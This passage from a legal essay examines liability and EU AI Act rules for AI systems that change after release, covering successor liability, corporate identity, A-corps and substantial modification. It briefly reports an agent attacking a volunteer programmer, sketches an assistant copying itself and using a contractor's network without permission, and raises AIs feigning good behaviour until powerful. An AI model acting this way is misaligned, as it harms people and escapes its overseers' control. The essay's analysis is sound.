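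Courts therefore make exceptions. *Phillips v. Cooper Laboratories* (1989), a California decision, lists the four traditional ones, and Diamantis collects the tests courts have used for some of them.

| Exception | What a court looks for | The ranking tool after the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The buyer agreed, openly or by implication, to take on the debts | Applies if the contract covers complaints about past rankings |
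| De facto merger | The same owners, managers, staff and premises, a seller that closes quickly, and a buyer that takes on the debts needed to keep trading | Could apply if the firm's owners receive shares in the buyer and its engineers move across |
| Mere continuation | The buyer is "merely a new hat for the seller" | Applies if the same people reopen under another name, but selling the same tool is not enough |
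| Fraud | The sale was a way to escape the seller's debts | Applies if the firm heard of the complaint and sold up to put its money out of reach |

Courts compare the people involved and the payments made. How much the buyer has retrained the model hardly matters to any of these tests, and the new name does not matter at all. A stranger who pays cash for an exact copy of the tool may therefore acquire it free of the firm's debts. The firm's old owners may still owe all of those debts even after retraining the tool beyond recognition.

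One later exception, from the Supreme Court of California's *Ray v. Alad Corp* (1977), does depend on the product. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Successor Liability* (2016), Herbert Ray sought damages after a defective ladder injured him. The company that made the ladder had sold its factory, stock, name and goodwill for an adequate price and dissolved. The buyer went on making the same ladders under the same name, with the same designs and staff, but it had neither made nor sold the one that injured Ray. None of the four traditional exceptions applied, but the court held the buyer strictly liable because Ray had no adequate remedy against the original maker, and because the buyer knew enough about the ladders to judge the risk, could spread the cost over its customers, and was profiting from the old company's reputation.

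If a court treated the ranking tool as a product, these reasons would bear on the renaming and the retraining. A buyer that keeps the tool's name and design is in much the same position as the ladder company. One that drops the name gives up some of the goodwill but keeps the customer list. One that retrains the model heavily may know little about how the old version behaved. Even so, the rule might not help the applicant if the complaint is that the firm carelessly left its update unchecked, because that is a claim of negligence. In *Monarch Bay II v. Professional Service Industries, Inc* (1999), the owner of an apartment complex damaged by a landslide sued a company that had bought the assets of an engineering firm involved in certifying the site. The court refused to extend the product-line rule to a negligence claim.

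All of this concerns harm from before the sale. If the buyer retrains the tool and the new version ranks someone unfairly, that person can hold the buyer to account for its own conduct without a rule about inherited debts. The buyer and seller can agree on who will bear the cost of past misconduct, but Financier Worldwide's *Inheriting the wind* warns that such terms do not always protect a buyer from enforcement by the authorities.

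### Whether a reformed company is a new one

Diamantis thinks criminal law takes continuity too far. He imagines an employee of a small company who commits a crime without her bosses' knowledge. A large company with excellent controls, also unaware of the crime, buys the business and applies its controls throughout. The buyer is now liable for the crime, though it could not have prevented it and has already fixed the weakness that allowed it. Shareholders and employees who did nothing wrong bear most of the cost of the fine.

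In *Corporate Essence and Identity in Criminal Law* (2019), he proposes instead that a company today is the same as a past offender if and only if it still has the organisational trait that caused the crime, which he calls its "criminal essence". A court would first find the cause, perhaps a reckless sales culture or a gap in the company's controls, and then ask whether any existing company still has it. If a company splits and both halves keep the trait, both are guilty. If a reform has removed the trait, no company is left to punish, though prosecutors can still charge the individuals who took part.

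Diamantis draws support from experiments on how people judge the identity of groups. In one, researchers described a school in Nazi Germany that had changed its administration. People were more inclined to say that it had become a different school if it had also replaced Nazi ideology with ordinary subjects in its teaching. He infers that we identify a group by the good or bad traits that drive its conduct. But "a different school" is ambiguous, as "the same pan" is. People may have meant only that the school had greatly improved, and presumably few of them would have excused it from paying the previous year's bills.

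Diamantis uses an invented bank, Fells Wargo, to answer the worry that the proposal rewards cosmetic change. The bank's staff opened false accounts because managers pressed them to sell eight accounts to every customer. The bank then adds "Re-Established" to its name, forces out its chief executive and sells its wealth-management division. If the pressure to sell remains, he says, the bank is still the offender, because neither a new name nor one resignation is likely to change a culture. The division's buyer takes on no guilt if that culture never reached the division.

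A cleverer company might commit a crime, keep the profit and then reform in earnest. Diamantis replies that this could work only once, since a real reform removes the disposition to offend. If whatever led the company to plan the trick survives, so does its guilt. He accepts that his rule would deter less than the present one, and suggests heavier fines for companies that prosecutors catch before they reform. The size of the increase depends on

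expected fine = chance of conviction × fine

Suppose a crime earns $10 million. If the chance of conviction is one half, a fine above $20 million makes the crime unprofitable on average. If a quick reform can cut the chance to one tenth, the fine has to exceed $100 million, and the company may not have that much. His rule covers only punishment, so it leaves other sanctions in place. Victims could still claim compensation from a company that had reformed.

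The reply about cosmetic change depends on a court's ability to recognise real change. Diamantis admits that nobody knows for certain which traits cause corporate crime, and that many companies' compliance programmes exist mainly on paper. Software is easier to examine in one respect, since the firm can run the old and new versions of the ranking tool on the same applications. But the court would also have to choose the right trait. If it chooses the tool's tendency to mark down career gaps, the firm can remove that tendency in June, let recruiters train the tool into another in July, and count as reformed each time it removes one. If the court instead chooses the firm's practice of training on corrections without checking the results, the firm counts as reformed only when it changes that practice. Only the second choice makes sense for a learning system, and it places the fault in the organisation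 rather than in the weights.

### Employees who pick up habits on the job

An AI agent that works for a company looks more like a member of its staff than like the company itself. An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that its employees commit within the scope of their jobs. Suppose a delivery driver is careful when a shop chain hires her, but learns from her colleagues to run red lights to finish her round on time. If she hits a cyclist, the chain cannot defend itself by saying that it hired a careful driver, because she was delivering its goods at the time.

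Arbel and colleagues cite the American tests for when this liability ends. Under the Restatement (Second) of Agency, conduct falls outside the job if it differs in kind from what the employer authorised, happens far outside the authorised time or place, or has too little to do with serving the employer. The 2006 version excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any of the employer's purposes. If the driver borrowed the van on a Sunday to go to a wedding, the chain would not normally be vicariously liable for an accident on the way. A Californian court found that a hospital was not vicariously liable for an employee's sexual assault. An employer can still be liable for its own carelessness, such as hiring someone it should have known was dangerous.

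By this standard, a gradual change in how a system does its work would not change its operator's responsibility. The ranking tool, for example, was still ranking the chain's applicants when it became unfair to women. The case of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a volunteer programmer, is harder to decide. If it had been a human assistant, its employer could have argued that writing personal attacks is a different kind of activity from contributing code. The volunteer could have answered, with what seems the better argument, that the assistant was still trying to get its code accepted, under instructions that included "Don't stand down".

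An employer can even be bound by a former employee. Actual authority is the power that an employer has given an employee. Apparent authority exists when the employer's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the employee has such power. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, dismissal ends actual authority but does not by itself end apparent authority, which lasts as long as the outsider's belief remains reasonable. If the chain dismisses its buyer on Friday and tells no one, and she orders her usual thousand coats from her usual supplier on Monday, the chain may have to pay for them.

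The same could happen with an agent that books interviews and sends job offers. Suppose the chain withdraws its permission to make offers but leaves it connected to the company's email account. A candidate who receives an offer from the usual address, in the usual form, has no reason to doubt it. She does not know whether the agent has changed since last month, and her claim would not depend on whether it had. The chain could avoid the problem by closing the account and telling candidates already in touch with the agent that it can no longer make offers.

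### Thin identity, thick identity and the A-corp

These rules assume that an outsider can find the employer. Arbel and colleagues expect this to become difficult, and illustrate the problem with a story set in 2030. A man lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his network has been using a defence contractor's access points without permission. One agent approved the connection, but nobody admits to running it, and several of the others no longer exist.

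An investigator would first need thin identity, which links the act to a human. Arbel and colleagues think this is necessary but not enough. The person may be abroad or have no money, and even a careful owner cannot check every decision, since people use agents to delegate decisions. They compare a legal system that could act only against the human to one in which Wal-Mart alone was liable when an employee went on a murderous rampage. The law also needs a way to influence the agent directly.

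To deter AI systems through punishment, the law needs thick identity, which means dividing models and their copies into stable units, each with coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues explain why with twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame and Betty does not care about her, punishment will never deter Betty. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, punishing either alone is useless, because she will gladly take the blame for the other. Penalties work only if they fall on the whole unit that shares a goal, which might be one copy of a program or a thousand.

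One proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The law would require its owners to disclose their identities, and a sale would take effect only once a public register recorded it. An AI manager holds a private key, a secret code that proves a message comes from the A-corp. The manager can issue weaker credentials to other AIs, such as one that allows purchases of up to $100, and a bank can check each credential against the register. The law would not treat these AIs as separate agents, so whatever an AI does with a valid credential would count as the A-corp's act, and the A-corp could not defend itself by blaming the AI.

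The register provides thin identity, and thick identity is supposed to emerge by itself. Whatever an AI is trying to achieve, it needs money and computing power, and it would hold both through its A-corp. If the A-corp harms someone, a court can take its assets. An AI manager therefore has a reason to give wide powers only to AIs that share its goals, and to watch the rest. A-corps whose managers choose badly will run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect the A-corps that survive to behave like single agents, without anyone having to decide which copies are really the same.

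They answer several objections, including that penalties cannot work on a program that feels neither fear nor pain. They reply that the program only has to adjust its behaviour when a penalty makes an action worse for its goal. This is plausible for an agent that plans and compares options, but not for the ranking tool, which will score applications the same way whatever a court takes from its owner.

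Another objection is that an AI might behave well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave, and that an A-corp would help it gain that power. Arbel and colleagues answer that an A-corp's property is visible and can be seized, that a lawful way of acquiring resources makes rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps would have an interest in resisting a rebel. They do not claim this solves the whole problem, and the threat of seizure lasts only while the courts can enforce it.

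The scheme could also leave AIs in control of much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues respond that the wealth from automation might otherwise go to a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and share out the proceeds. Voters could also keep A-corps out of critical industries. This response is reasonable about money but less convincing about power, because it assumes that human voters will remain in charge, which is part of what the objectors doubt.

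### Whether an A-corp would fix an owner for a changing system

An A-corp would keep its name, property and debts however often its weights, prompts or models changed, as an ordinary company does when its staff change. If MJ Rathbun had acted through one, the volunteer could have found its owner without waiting for an anonymous confession. Arbel and colleagues doubt that people would register voluntarily in every case where it matters. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle, for example, never chose to deal with it, so could not have insisted on seeing its credentials. They would eventually require agents that deal with the public to register. An operator who wanted to stay anonymous could still break the law, but would find it harder to buy computing power or open an account.

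An injured person who finds the owner may still not recover the full loss. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so an owner who put $1,000 into an A-corp would normally lose no more than that, even if it did $1 million of damage. They point out that courts can already make owners pay personally when a company has too little capital or serves as a cover for fraud, and that owners remain liable for their own wrongs. They would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it. If the original owner sold the A-corp, it would keep its debts and the buyer would become the registered owner, while the seller would be liable only for any fault of her own.

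The owner also may not be the party that changed the system. If the shop chain owned an A-corp that ran its recruitment, the software firm would still write the monthly updates. The rejected applicant would find the chain listed in the register, although the firm knows more about how corrections alter the weights. Such updates also weaken the argument for thick identity. An AI manager can choose its colleagues carefully, but it cannot stop a developer from retraining it, and one update could change the goals of every AI in the company overnight. The legal unit would survive and keep its debts, but the register could not show whether it still had the goals that the earlier penalties were meant to influence.

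### Staff can answer for themselves

Vicarious liability makes the employer liable as well as the employee. Arbel and colleagues note that American employees remain liable for wrongs they commit at work. The driver who ran the red light can lose her licence and apologise to the cyclist. She could also have refused to copy her colleagues. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty to cheating on emissions tests, prosecutors also charged six of its executives. Diamantis relies on such prosecutions to make his own proposal tolerable, because somebody may still be punished after the company has reformed. But he concedes that a company sometimes commits a crime when no individual in it has.

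That exception could become common with AI. List and Pettit hold that a company itself can be fit to blame if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can judge the options, and controls which one it takes. A company's board can judge the options by debating whether its update is fair. The ranking tool cannot consider that question. Deleting its numerical weights may protect the next applicant, but it would not punish anyone.

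Employees and AI agents differ most when the employee alone would normally be liable. If a company's driver crashes on a private trip to a wedding, the cyclist she hits may have no claim against the company, but he can still sue her. If an AI agent abandons its task and does something its operator never wanted, excusing the operator on the same ground would leave the victim with nobody to sue, unless the developer or someone else was at fault. The rule that excuses employers is fair because the victim can still hold the employee liable. Since an AI agent can't be held liable in the same way, the rule should not extend to its operator.

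## When a change makes a new system under safety rules

Dog keepers and companies usually remain responsible however much the dog or company changes. Change matters much more in product safety law, because regulators rely on tests done before release, and those tests are useful only while the product still behaves as it did when it passed. The EU's AI Act therefore sets out when a changed AI system counts as new and must be tested again.

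The rule covers only high-risk systems, which include AI that screens job applicants and AI in many medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider (the Act's word for the developer) must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. The European Commission says in its FAQ that, for other systems, changes after release in principle have no legal implications. The rule would not have applied to the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, since a general chat assistant is not in itself a high-risk system. It would apply to the software firm's ranking tool if the firm sold it in the EU.

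### What counts as a substantial modification

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a "substantial modification". The current wording appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, and it amounts to this:

substantial = unforeseen AND (compliance affected OR purpose modified)

A change is unforeseen if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment. A new layout for the recruiters' screen would not be substantial even if nobody had planned it, because it affects neither the tool's purpose nor its compliance. A change the provider planned for is not substantial either, but the system must still meet the requirements afterwards.

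Under Article 43(4), a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, even if nobody will sell the new version and the current customer keeps using it. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, an official explanatory note, adds that the system "should be considered to be a new AI system". The recital is slightly broader than the definition of substantial modification because it includes changes that may affect compliance, such as a new operating system, while the definition covers only changes that do. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not override its articles, so a firm that changed the operating system and found no effect on compliance would have a good argument that it needed no new assessment.

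A system that counts as new under these rules may not need to be fully retested. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), Daniel Schnurr's paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, traces the test for a new system to older EU rules on products such as machinery. Under the Commission's handbook on those rules, a manufacturer that modifies a product does not have to repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect. If regulators apply the same practice to AI, the firm would have to repeat its fairness test but could keep its evidence that the tool recognises a forklift licence. The law would then require new evidence only where the tool might be materially different, and nobody would have to decide whether it was numerically the same tool.

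### Learning that the provider planned for

The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Under Article 43(4), changes to such a system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the provider must have assessed them.

The firm cannot know in advance how recruiters' corrections will change its tool, so whether the exception applies depends on what "determined in advance" requires. If the firm's documentation did not mention retraining, the monthly updates would be unforeseen, and the first one to affect compliance would be a substantial modification. If the documentation said only that the tool retrains every month on recruiters' corrections, the firm could argue that it had foreseen the updates. But the exception covers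 changes in performance, and the firm had described only a procedure. Nobody had determined in advance that the tool would go from recommending 38 of every 100 women to 26.

The firm could also have set a limit, for example that the women's rate must stay at least 0.8 times the men's. If the women's rate falls steadily, the thirteenth update breaks this limit, the same update at which the tool lost its identity on Ferrario's criterion. From then on, the tool would be a new system under the Act.

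The CERRE paper supports this last reading. It states that learning must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment because changes beyond them could create new risks. Without this requirement, a provider could exempt everything its system might ever learn by adding one sentence to the documentation. But the definition of substantial modification contains no figure like 0.8, so the firm would have to choose and defend its own.

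It would also do so largely unsupervised, because under Article 43(2), in the text published by Osborne Clarke, providers of hiring tools carry out the conformity assessment without an outside body. The firm that profits from the monthly update therefore decides how much unfairness its plan allows, and a regulator may not see the plan until something has gone wrong. However, Article 15 separately requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later ones. A plan that let the women's rate fall without limit would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

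### Change control plans for medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version of the same idea. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has instead allowed it to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without applying again.

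Guidance that the FDA completed in December 2024 divides a plan for AI software into three parts. The ranking tool is not a medical device, but a comparable plan for it might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer sets out | An equivalent for the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes it intends to make, and whether every copy changes in the same way or each site's copy changes separately | Monthly retraining on each customer's own corrections, so that customers' versions differ |
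| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks fixed in advance | Release an update only if the women's rate is at least 0.8 of the men's on a reserved set of applications |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, compared with the device without them | Compare the current version with the released one, as well as with last month's |

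Comparing the updated device with the unmodified one protects against slow drift. Besides describing the training procedure, the plan sets pass marks, and the manufacturer cannot release an update under the plan if it fails them.

One early example is Caption Guidance, software from Caption Health that helps a health worker hold and move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and singled out the company's use of a predetermined change control plan in an action plan the following year. The task suits such a plan because experts can judge whether the pictures are good enough for a diagnosis, so the maker can test an improved version against a fixed standard.

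The FDA's approach is harder to apply to open-ended learning. The FDA expects a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and "the agent will learn from its users" does not meet that standard. The approach's main advantage over the EU's rule for hiring tools is that someone outside the company reads the plan before the changes begin. But the review causes delay, and reviewing every recruiting product this way would require many more reviewers than either the EU or the United States now has for the purpose.

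### Retraining, new settings and a new model

The main example in the CERRE paper closely resembles the shop chain. A retailer buys a tool that the vendor has assessed for ranking applicants to entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department then uses the tool to choose employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the vendor's assessment did not anticipate it, because the purpose, the data and the functions have all changed.

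Real changes usually come one at a time. Schnurr describes several that are much harder to classify, and mostly leaves open how to classify them.

| Change | Why it might be substantial | What could keep it outside the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The HR department retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications | Results may shift between groups of applicants | The first assessment covered retraining and the results stay within its limits |
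| The HR department changes how much each criterion counts and lowers the cut-off | Different people reach the shortlist | The vendor assessed the full range of settings |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one | Accuracy changes significantly | The first assessment covered replacements and how to test them |
| The retailer uses the tool for all its jobs, not only entry-level ones | It affects more people and ranks them for jobs the vendor never tested | The first assessment covered those jobs |

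Routine retraining fits the learning exception best, provided the vendor set limits on the results. In this version of the case, the retailer does the retraining, so it needs to know those limits and be able to check that the results stay within them.

The effect of a change in settings is easy to underestimate because the model stays the same. Suppose an applicant scores 0.9 for skill and 0.4 for availability. If availability counts for 20% of the total, her score is 0.80. If a manager raises its share to 50%, her score falls to 0.65, and with a cut-off of 0.7 she drops off the shortlist. Anyone who asks for fixed hours could lose out in this way without any retraining. The vendor built the settings, so it can test the extremes and block any that produce unfair results. It should not be able to blame the customer for using a setting that it offered but never tested.

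The new underlying model is the change least like learning, because nothing that happened in use produced it and the vendor chose when to install it. Including such a replacement would stretch the learning exception, although the general definition might still exclude one that the vendor had planned and knew how to test. Either way, the vendor made the change, so it remains the provider and would have to carry out any new assessment.

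In all these cases the answer depends on what the first assessment covered, and Schnurr points out that providers can choose its breadth strategically. A broad assessment costs more upfront because the provider has to show that the tool complies across the whole range, but it lets customers change more without a new assessment. A narrow one is cheaper, but more of the customers' changes then count as substantial modifications. Since a customer who makes a substantial modification takes over the provider's duties, a provider could hand on its responsibility sooner by assessing as little as possible. Buyers should therefore check the scope of the assessment carefully, as well as the price.

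Many small updates could also add up to a large change without any one of them being substantial. The CERRE paper suggests checking periodically whether a series of updates together amounts to a substantial modification. Schnurr wants to weigh this against the extra work for providers. The work seems worth it for a system that changes every month, like the shop chain's tool.

It is also unclear whether an A/B test inside a product already on sale counts as research or as use of a modified system, because the Act exempts research and testing before release but not "testing in real world conditions". For high-risk systems, the Act allows such testing under conditions that include a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. A developer that updated a high-risk system several times a day, as Cursor updates its coding model, could hardly meet these conditions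 for each version.

### When one update alters other systems

The rule assumes that the system whose behaviour changes is the one somebody modified. The CERRE paper gives a hospital example in which this assumption fails. Four companies each supply a separately assessed AI system:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications before an operation.
- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic and takes account of A's estimate.
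- System C watches for deterioration on the ward, with a more sensitive alarm for patients whom A rated high-risk.
- System D helps allocate beds and plan discharges, partly using C's results.

The maker of System A retrains it on data from a larger and more recent group of patients, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. The update follows a change control plan declared in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But Systems B and C may now receive risk scores that differ from the ones their makers used in testing, and C may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

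Suppose A's high-risk class starts at 10%, and the update lowers an 80-year-old man's estimated risk from 12% to 8%. The new estimate may well be better, but C now treats him as low-risk and waits for a larger change in his pulse or blood pressure before it raises the alarm. The makers of C chose those alarm levels when patients like him were in the high-risk class.

Schnurr finds it unclear who should be responsible, because the problem can arise without a substantial modification to any single system. The maker of A may not know that C exists, and the maker of C may not know that A has changed. Only the hospital knows that the two are connected, but it probably cannot test them as thoroughly as their makers can. A reasonable arrangement would be for the maker of A to announce the change in A's scores, the hospital to pass the warning on, and the maker of C to say whether its tests of C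 still hold. Without such an arrangement, patients could become less safe even if each company followed its own plan.

### When a customer or consultant becomes the provider

European Commission's *Article 25*, the official text as amended in July 2026, makes someone other than the original provider the provider of a high-risk system in any of three situations:

1. They put their own name or trademark on it.
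2. They make a substantial modification and it remains high-risk.
3. They change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider "of that specific AI system". Few rules are this clear about when a developer's duties end. The word "specific" means this applies only to the modified copy. If a consultant substantially modified the shop chain's copy, the firm would no longer be that copy's provider, but would still be the provider of the hotel group's unchanged copy.

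The original provider must still cooperate with the new one by supplying the information, technical access and other help that the new provider reasonably needs to meet its obligations. The 2026 amendment specifies that this includes, where relevant, technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. If the firm knew that its tool picks up recruiters' prejudices, it would have to tell the new provider.

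A provider can avoid this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. The exemption helps the maker of a general chat assistant but apparently not the firm, whose tool was high-risk from the start. The CERRE paper raises the question of what form such a prohibition should take and whether the provider must also build technical barriers. It also finds no direct duty on a modifier to notify the original provider. So the firm might stop being the provider without knowing it and keep sending updates tested only on the old version.

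*Article 25* separately requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools or services to agree in writing on the information and help the provider will need. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the roles the Act defines. The amended text exempts free and open-source tools from the written agreement, but not general-purpose models. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download may therefore need a written agreement with a business it has never heard of, and it is hard to see how that would work in practice.

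The rule is easiest to apply when one outsider clearly makes the change. In the shop chain's case, no single party did, but the firm designed the update. If the tool then goes outside the limits of the first assessment, the more natural reading is that the firm has modified its own system, so it remains the provider and has to reassess it. The result would be different if the chain had bypassed a lock and retrained the tool against the firm's instructions. If the chain had hired a consultant to do so, it would be unclear from the text whether the new provider was the consultant who did the training or the chain that ordered it.

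The chain has duties even if it never becomes the provider. Under Article 26, in the text published by Osborne Clarke, an operator of a high-risk system must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. If the operator has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the regulator and stop using the system. An operator that controls the input data must also ensure that the data are relevant and representative. But the Act defines input data as what a system uses to produce an output, which fits a job application better than a recruiter's correction, which is closer to training data. The operator's duty may therefore not cover the data that made the tool unfair, which is another reason to hold the firm to its duty to control feedback.

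### Purposes that nobody chose

Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in instructions, sales materials and technical documents. This definition works for a tool that only ranks applicants, but less well for an AI agent that can choose its own steps.

Suppose a manager tells a general-purpose office agent to fill a vacancy by Friday. The agent reads the CVs, ranks the applicants and invites the top five to interview. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, but the provider never intended it, and the manager did not explicitly ask for it. According to the CERRE paper, Article 25 is "not well-suited" to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour rather than from someone's decision about how to use them.

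A person can drift into the same use without an agent. Schnurr imagines HR staff who first ask a chat assistant to summarise CVs and later have it compare the candidates systematically. At some point they are using it to assess applicants, though no one has decided to make it a hiring tool. A strict rule would turn many employers into providers, while a lenient one would let them use a chat assistant for work that the Act regulates when it is done with a specialised tool.

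The test for substantial modification does not help here, because it compares a system with its first conformity assessment, and a general assistant never had one. The European Commission says the Act's existing definitions are enough to cover AI agents, but calls its thinking on agents preliminary. Even if the Act covers an agent, that does not settle who has to assess it when its work becomes high-risk. The operator seems the better choice if it gave the agent access to the CVs and could have refused, and the provider if it advertised the agent as able to handle any office task and built in no way to limit it.

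### Compute thresholds for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and these rules apply whatever systems people build with the models. Someone who modifies such a model can become the provider of a new model. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes the company that makes the original model from those that fine-tune it, build it into a product or use the product. Anyone who fine-tunes a model therefore needs to know how much training would make them a provider.

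The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 base the answer on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative measure of this they use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes. The modifier becomes a provider if

compute used for the modification ÷ compute used for the original model > 1/3

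If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses one third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk (the most capable class) and one third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. Its duties as a provider then cover only the modification, so it must document its own training data but not the original company's.

A common estimate puts training compute at about six operations per weight for each token of training text. If the modifier trains all of the same model's weights, the number of weights cancels out, and the ratio is simply

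tokens used for the modification ÷ tokens used for the original training

If a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would have to train it on more than 5 trillion more to cross the threshold. Betley and colleagues used only 6,000 examples to make GPT-4o give harmful advice on subjects unrelated to those examples. Assuming 500 tokens per example, that is 3 million tokens. The threshold is more than 1.6 million times higher.

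The threshold lets a company work out before it starts whether it will take on a provider's duties, and it spares thousands of small businesses that fine-tune a model on their own letters from those duties. But compute measures the effort put into a change, which is a poor guide to how the change affects the system's behavior. The threshold also misses changes that involve no training, such as removing every filter around a model. The CERRE paper lists new tools, rewritten standing instructions, weaker safety filters and different arrangements for human oversight among the changes that can alter the risk of a high-risk system.

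Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The Regulation of Fine-Tuning*, classify the ways of modifying a model and propose a test for whether a change introduces or increases a risk. The test combines a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured attempt to identify the harm a change might cause. This could catch a modification that uses little compute but removes a model's refusal to help with weapons. However, it is less predictable than a compute threshold alone, and it relies on the people who want to make the change to imagine its harms. They could easily have missed the effect that Betley and colleagues found. Running the same broad safety tests before and after the change would have been more likely to reveal it.

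A modification below the one-third compute threshold can still have legal consequences. If a company fine-tunes a high-risk hiring tool on a few thousand old personnel files, the ordinary test for substantial modification still applies, because it has no compute minimum. The larger gap is for products that are not classed as high-risk. A business could fine-tune a model, sell it as a coding assistant and fall under neither rule, even if the training had made the assistant dangerous.

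### Where the rules stand

None of the duties on high-risk systems applies to the ranking tool yet. The EU has postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, dated 8 July 2026. The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports, and came into force three days later. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028.

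The delay was partly due to late technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on AI providers' quality management systems, and were still working on the rest.

The Commission has also promised guidelines on substantial modification and on the duties of companies along the supply chain. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists both as in preparation, but by late November 2026 the Commission had apparently published neither, even in draft. Its latest step was a draft template for the assessment of fundamental rights that public bodies and some private companies must make before using certain high-risk systems. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments until 15 January 2027.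 These organisations must update their answers if the facts change during use, and this duty would apply to a public employment office that bought the ranking tool.

The Commission could borrow from its work on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products with a similar definition of substantial modification. According to the CERRE paper, under the draft guidance on that law, a software update is assessed by whether it creates new ways to attack a product or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. The draft also gives worked examples of changes that count as substantial modifications and changes that don't. The Commission has since issued guidance on the law (European Commission, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). A similar set of examples for AI would be most useful if it included a tool that learns,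 with figures for how much its results may change.

The postponement also makes changes to older systems more important. According to the European Commission's published answers, the rules apply to most high-risk systems released before 2 August 2026 only if somebody significantly modifies them. Those answers predate the amendment. So does a commentary in which the law firm Slaughter and May expected that cut-off to stay the same when the other dates moved. A firm with an older tool therefore has a reason not to change it, even if a change would make it fairer. If the tool retrains itself every month, it will keep changing unless someone switches the updates off, and the firm will have to work out whether two years of corrections have already modified it significantly.

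## Who pays when a changed system causes damage

Safety rules determine who has to test a changed system, while product liability law covers claims by people the system has already hurt. The EU has rewritten its product liability law with software in mind. The new law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. Liability under it is strict, but an injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage.

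The directive counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. Under Recital 24, discrimination and purely financial loss are not by themselves grounds for a claim, so the woman whom the ranking tool put near the bottom cannot use the directive. If the rejections had made her clinically ill, she could try to claim, but she would have to show that the tool was unsafe as well as unfair.

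Wagner (2024) defends this limit in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*. A court finds a defect by examining a product's features, but for a complaint about privacy or dignity it must weigh one person's rights against another's freedom of speech. Open-ended liability for financial loss would also upset how people have divided risks by contract. These are good reasons for leaving out a chatbot that insults somebody, but they are weaker for the ranking tool, because its unfairness is a feature that a tester can measure and the applicant has no contract with the software firm.

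A machine that can injure people is a better test of the directive. Suppose the shop chain also buys cleaning robots, which stop at least 100 cm from anyone in their way. Staff in a hurry press a button to make them keep going. The maker's monthly update treats each press as a sign that the robot stopped too early, and shortens the stopping distance by 1 cm. Eventually a robot runs into a shopper and breaks her hip.

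### Learning as a factor in defectiveness

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. The ability to learn is not a defect in itself, but under Recital 32 a manufacturer that builds a product that can "develop unexpected behaviour" should still be liable for any resulting harm. Animal law also treats unpredictability as a reason to impose liability. A warning in the manual would not be enough, since under Recital 31 a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

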